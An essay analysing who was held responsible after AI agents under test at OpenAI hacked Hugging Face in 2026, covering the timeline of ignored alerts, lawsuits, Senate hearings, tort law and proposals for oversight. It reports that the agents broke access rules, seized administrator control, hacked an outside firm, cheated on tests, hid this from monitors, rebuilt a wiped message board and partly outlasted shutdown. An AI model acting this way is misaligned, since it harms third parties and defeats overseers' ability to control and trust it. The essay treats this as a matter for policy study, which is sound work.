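In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. (An agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.) The damage was small compared with the disasters officials worry about. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But the break-in led to investigations, lawsuits and bills in Congress, which give some idea of whom officials blame when a developer's own decisions go wrong.

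### Sixty-four days of decisions

No human directed the agents' individual steps, but OpenAI's staff decided several times to let the experiments continue. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) pieced together the sequence of events, mostly from OpenAI's disclosures.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
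| 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Let the experiments continue |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' activity in the research network | Decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert showed that agents had administrator-level control of an internal system | Made partial repairs, then resumed the evaluation on 7 July |
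| 10–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | No shutdown |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | No shutdown |
| 19–20 July | A further alert came, and OpenAI confirmed that its own models were involved | Announced this publicly on 21 July |
| 23–29 July | The shutdown took six days | Shut down the research models on 23 July, stopped training and running them on 25 July, and found one last copy still active on 29 July |

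The decision to resume on 7 July is the hardest to defend. Staff already knew that agents had taken control of one of OpenAI's own systems, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

The failure to act in May is easier to forgive, though Nguyen and colleagues describe it as ignoring a warning. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly found that engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). The decision on 27 June falls somewhere in between. On-call staff made it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It isn't obvious that whoever was on call should have been deciding whether an experiment was too dangerous to continue.

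OpenAI also controlled much of the early investigation. It promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). In August it published a 37-page report, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. Those dates excluded the three earlier warnings and the slow shutdown, so the groups could explain in detail how the agents worked together but not why people had let them continue.

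During these weeks the Commerce Department was testing GPT-5.6 before its public launch on 9 July. The attack began the next day, from an experiment inside OpenAI. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) reasonably conclude that governments need to supervise development and testing as well as public releases.

### Whom officials blamed

Nearly everyone who took action blamed OpenAI, and hardly anyone looked closely at the government.

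| Who acted | When | Whom they blamed | Attention to the government's own role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives Lieu and Moran, AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | OpenAI's model, which they cited as evidence for their bill | Some: the bill would give the government a power to order shutdowns |
| Attorneys general of 15 states | August | OpenAI, for failing to test responsibly | None evident |
| Senator Hawley, investigation and hearing | September | OpenAI's leaders, for "reckless" decisions | Some: witnesses described gaps in the law |
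| Senator Van Hollen, letter | 10 September | OpenAI, which he asked to give federal cyber agencies more information | Little: the request implied that the agencies knew too little |
| Federal Trade Commission | September and October | Nobody yet | None evident |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, private lawsuit | 29 September | OpenAI, for breaking a computer-access law | None evident |
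| Senators Hawley and Murphy, liability bill | About 1 October | Companies that develop or operate agents | None evident |
| California's attorney general, lawsuit | 16 November | OpenAI, for unsafe testing and misleading the public | None in the complaint's opening pages |

Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, asked OpenAI for internal communications and for the reasoning behind its leaders' decisions. He also accused the company of giving the outside researchers too little information (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to appear at the Senate hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI gave an explanation by publishing its own report, but it has not been fully accountable because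 it didn't send its chief executive to answer questions.

The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has stronger powers. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, though a subpoena is not an accusation. The commission investigates businesses, so it is unlikely to ask whether other parts of the government should have acted.

California went furthest. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and attributes it to a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, while Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information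 and redacted messages.

The lawsuit seeks court orders to require changes and take away any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation of a law on unfair business practices. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalty would be only $400,000. Counting misled customers instead could make it far larger. The court orders probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

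An OpenAI spokesman said Bonta was singling the company out over a problem that every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That claim has some support. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI restarted its evaluation on 7 July.

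Bonta had cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 and signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. This seems to be the committee that later oversaw OpenAI's review of the break-in. In May 2026, less than three weeks before the first warning, a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal. They were worried about OpenAI's charitable mission, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), so they can't be said to have predicted the attack.

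The opening pages of Bonta's complaint don't mention the agreement. That is weak evidence of blame avoidance, because a prosecutor has no reason to list the state's mistakes in a lawsuit against someone else. A legislative committee would be better placed to ask what Bonta's office did to check the security commitments. California's Office of Emergency Services is supposed to receive summaries of the risks from models used internally, so the committee could also ask whether it received one from OpenAI and what it did next. A congressional committee could ask whether OpenAI told the Commerce Department's testers about the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

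These events fit the prediction that officials will point to whoever made the decision and suffer little damage themselves, but officials with no interest in avoiding blame would also have pointed to OpenAI, since its staff made the decisions. The lack of interest in the government's own role is stronger evidence, though the harm was small and few voters were demanding an explanation from ministers or senators. After a deadly attack, politicians would find it much harder to keep the discussion on the company.

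The prediction that officials step in when inaction becomes embarrassing has better support. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's announcement. Hawley opened his investigation seven weeks after the announcement, in the same week that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned over safety. Hawley cited Coxon's warnings in his letter, and *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, suggests that lawmakers were partly responding to them. But OpenAI had released its technical report only two weeks before the investigation opened, so Hawley also had new evidence to act on.

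### The argument over "rogue" agents

Hawley called his hearing "Rogue AI" and asked Altman who is liable "when AI goes rogue". Nguyen and colleagues think this language is a mistake. They argue that agents do what their developers' choices lead them to do, and that OpenAI's managers set the agents' goals and the limits on their behaviour. They would rather call the break-in a conventional failure of operational and technical safeguards, for which a company can be held responsible. They warn that starting an investigation from the model's behaviour risks "building the company's defense for it".

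The word "rogue" could matter in court because it suggests something that nobody saw coming, and a company is usually not liable for an injury it couldn't have foreseen. It may matter to the public too, since participants in the racist photo-tagging experiment blamed the company less when they had to divide blame between it and an AI with a humanlike mind. Bonta evidently agrees with Nguyen and colleagues. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he told reporters, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

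The best reply is that the models' behaviour was also a cause, and that better security won't remove it. At the Senate hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. The hack of Hugging Face grew out of that effort. According to the UN panel, OpenAI at one point wiped the agents' message board, and the agents built another within days of the evaluation restarting. If a model tends to behave like this, a company could fix every fault in its test environment and still have the same problem when it releases the model to customers.

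METR wants independent researchers to look for root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. An investigation that looked only at who ignored which alert would not answer these questions.

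I think the two sides disagree less than it seems.

 

People at OpenAI decided how to train the agents, so an inquiry into why the models cheated can implicate managers as easily as clear them. Evidence about the agents' behaviour helps the company only if investigators don't go on to examine the company's decisions. Bonta's case depends on that behaviour. He accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing models that ignored instructions, cheated and tried to deceive monitors, and that record would make the attack foreseeable.

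Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that these agents couldn't be controlled. That seems true in that OpenAI eventually switched them off. But the UN panel warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. An investigation limited to missed alerts might overlook that danger.

### Suing a company and suing the government

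Two years before the break-in, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) described a hypothetical company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. The authors thought the company could be liable under existing law for failing to take reasonable precautions. A decision like the one on 7 July to restart the evaluation would be central to such a case, because a jury could ask whether a careful company would have made it.

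OpenAI's point that every major lab has the same problem might suggest that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it would also make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

Suing the federal government is much harder. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people seek compensation for carelessness by federal employees, but not when the employees were exercising discretion over policy. A pedestrian run over by a postal worker can sue, but if an agency decides to inspect only some of the products it regulates, people injured by an uninspected product generally can't.

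The Supreme Court applied this exception to aviation in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). A fire on a Boeing 707 had killed more than 120 people, and the airline and the victims' families argued that the government had certified the aircraft negligently. The Court rejected the claim because officials had made a policy choice to check some of the manufacturers' work and trust them with the rest. An agency that relied on a developer's safety tests would probably have the same protection.

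The protection doesn't cover officials who ignore a specific legal duty, because they have no discretion to do so. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family's lawsuit proceed over a vaccine that had given their baby polio. The family alleged that an agency had licensed the vaccine without first obtaining test data that the law required. A law that required an agency to obtain certain test results before approving a frontier model could therefore expose the government to lawsuits, while a voluntary framework with unpublished standards almost certainly wouldn't.

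If the government leaves a release decision to a developer, voters may have no official to hold responsible, but victims can still sue the company. This isn't much of an argument for leaving decisions to developers, because if an agency made the final decision, the company would usually remain liable and voters could hold an official responsible too. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts normally treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability.

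Responsibility can also fall on neither the developer nor the regulator. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval for medical devices blocked most state-law suits against the manufacturer, because a statute passed by Congress overrode state requirements. If Congress passed a similar statute for frontier models, victims might be unable to sue either the developer or the agency that approved its model. Private certification that came with protection from lawsuits would carry a similar risk, and there might be no agency head to question.

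Several bills would push the law in the other direction. One of them, the Hawley–Murphy bill, would amend the main federal law against hacking. According to a Chinese-language report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), developers could face criminal and civil liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could enforce this, and Murphy said executives might go to prison. The bill would make it harder for a company to blame its agents, but courts would have to decide much of what counts as "reasonable". Companies sometimes have a good reason to remove a model's safeguards during tests, since they can't otherwise learn what it can do.

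Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, urged lawmakers to go further and consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. The company would have to pay even if it had been careful. This would make the argument about rogue agents much weaker, because a victim wouldn't have to prove that a manager made a bad decision. Ohm also said that criminal laws often require proof of human intent, which is hard to find when software chose the steps.

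Two other proposals concern who can sue. An earlier bill by Hawley and Senator Durbin would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product-liability claims (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hugging Face was such a third party, since it was attacked by agents it had not chosen to use.

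### Harms too large to pay for

Lawsuits work best when the harm is large enough to be worth suing over and small enough for the company to pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is worth $50 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million a year. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $50 million a year.

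Now suppose a better test environment would halve the risk and cost $100 million a year. It would save the public $250 million a year on average, so it is worth building. But it would save the developer only $25 million a year, so a developer that cared only about money wouldn't build it. Raising the damages wouldn't help, because the existing damages would already bankrupt the developer.

Van der Merwe and colleagues make this point about very large harms and conclude that lawsuits can't replace regulation. They add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability when it would be enormous, and that a final judgment can take years or decades. Most good claims settle before a judge rules, so the public may not learn what happened. Victims must also show that a particular developer's model caused their injury. This was easy for Hugging Face, because OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible,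 but a person whose bank password was stolen may never find out that AI was involved.

### Keeping someone answerable

If neither voters nor courts can be relied on after a disaster, it would help to settle beforehand who must answer for each decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose naming a person responsible for every consequential decision, giving an outside supervisor the authority to stop a system, and publishing how long a developer takes to build and how long anyone takes to check.

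The first measure would have applied most directly to the break-in. Before acting on a decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. The supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. At OpenAI, the record would have named the people who let the evaluation continue on 27 June and restarted it on 7 July. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the named person to be senior, so it would also have been harder for the company to leave those decisions to whoever was on call.

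A person named as responsible can easily become a scapegoat. Volkswagen's American head blamed a couple of software engineers, and Ofqual's chief regulator resigned while the education secretary stayed. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by having reviewers judge a decision on the evidence available at the time, not on its outcome. Someone who answered a warning in writing would have a defence if the decision turned out badly, unlike someone who ignored it. They also recognise that a person who fears blame may refuse every risk, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients.

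People who object also need protection. Nguyen and colleagues report that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees who saw them may hesitate to put an objection in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose withholding objectors' names from the public but not from the supervisor.

The second measure, a supervisor who can stop a system, would fill the largest gap. The outside groups that OpenAI now lets in can examine its models but can't stop an experiment. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical means to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. After a disaster, people could ask an official with that power why she hadn't used it. Politicians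 who mainly wanted to avoid blame would have little reason to create such a job, so it is mildly encouraging that a member of each party supports the bill.

But officials can't use a power to stop a system if they don't know what is happening. In July, the department would have learned of the attack only if OpenAI or Hugging Face had told it, and OpenAI claims that it didn't realise it had lost control until Hugging Face informed it. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it also lacked information. Van Hollen's request for more information therefore usefully complements the bill. A duty to report serious alerts within a day or two would be even better, because nobody would have to wait for a company to understand what its alerts meant.

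The third measure is meant to show whether anyone had time to check a system before its developer moved on. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending a minute on each would need about 29 working weeks to read them. OpenAI restarted its evaluation two days after the alert of 5 July, and METR says a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Publishing the time needed for a check alongside the time available would make the gap obvious, but a company could shrink the gap by checking less thoroughly, so an outsider would have to define what counts as a check.

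Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for very little at first. A lab could publish its named decision makers and its two numbers on its own, without slowing down. Contracts could later give outsiders the power to stop a system, and laws could make the arrangement permanent. A modest start is more likely to happen, but until outsiders have that power, a developer would still be judging itself, as it does now under its safety framework. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record alone makes people explain their decisions but imposes no consequences.

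The same rules could apply to government. If officials had the power to stop a model, a law could require them to record each serious warning they received, who decided whether to act on it, and why. They would probably still be protected from lawsuits over their policy judgments, but a committee would know whom to call to testify.
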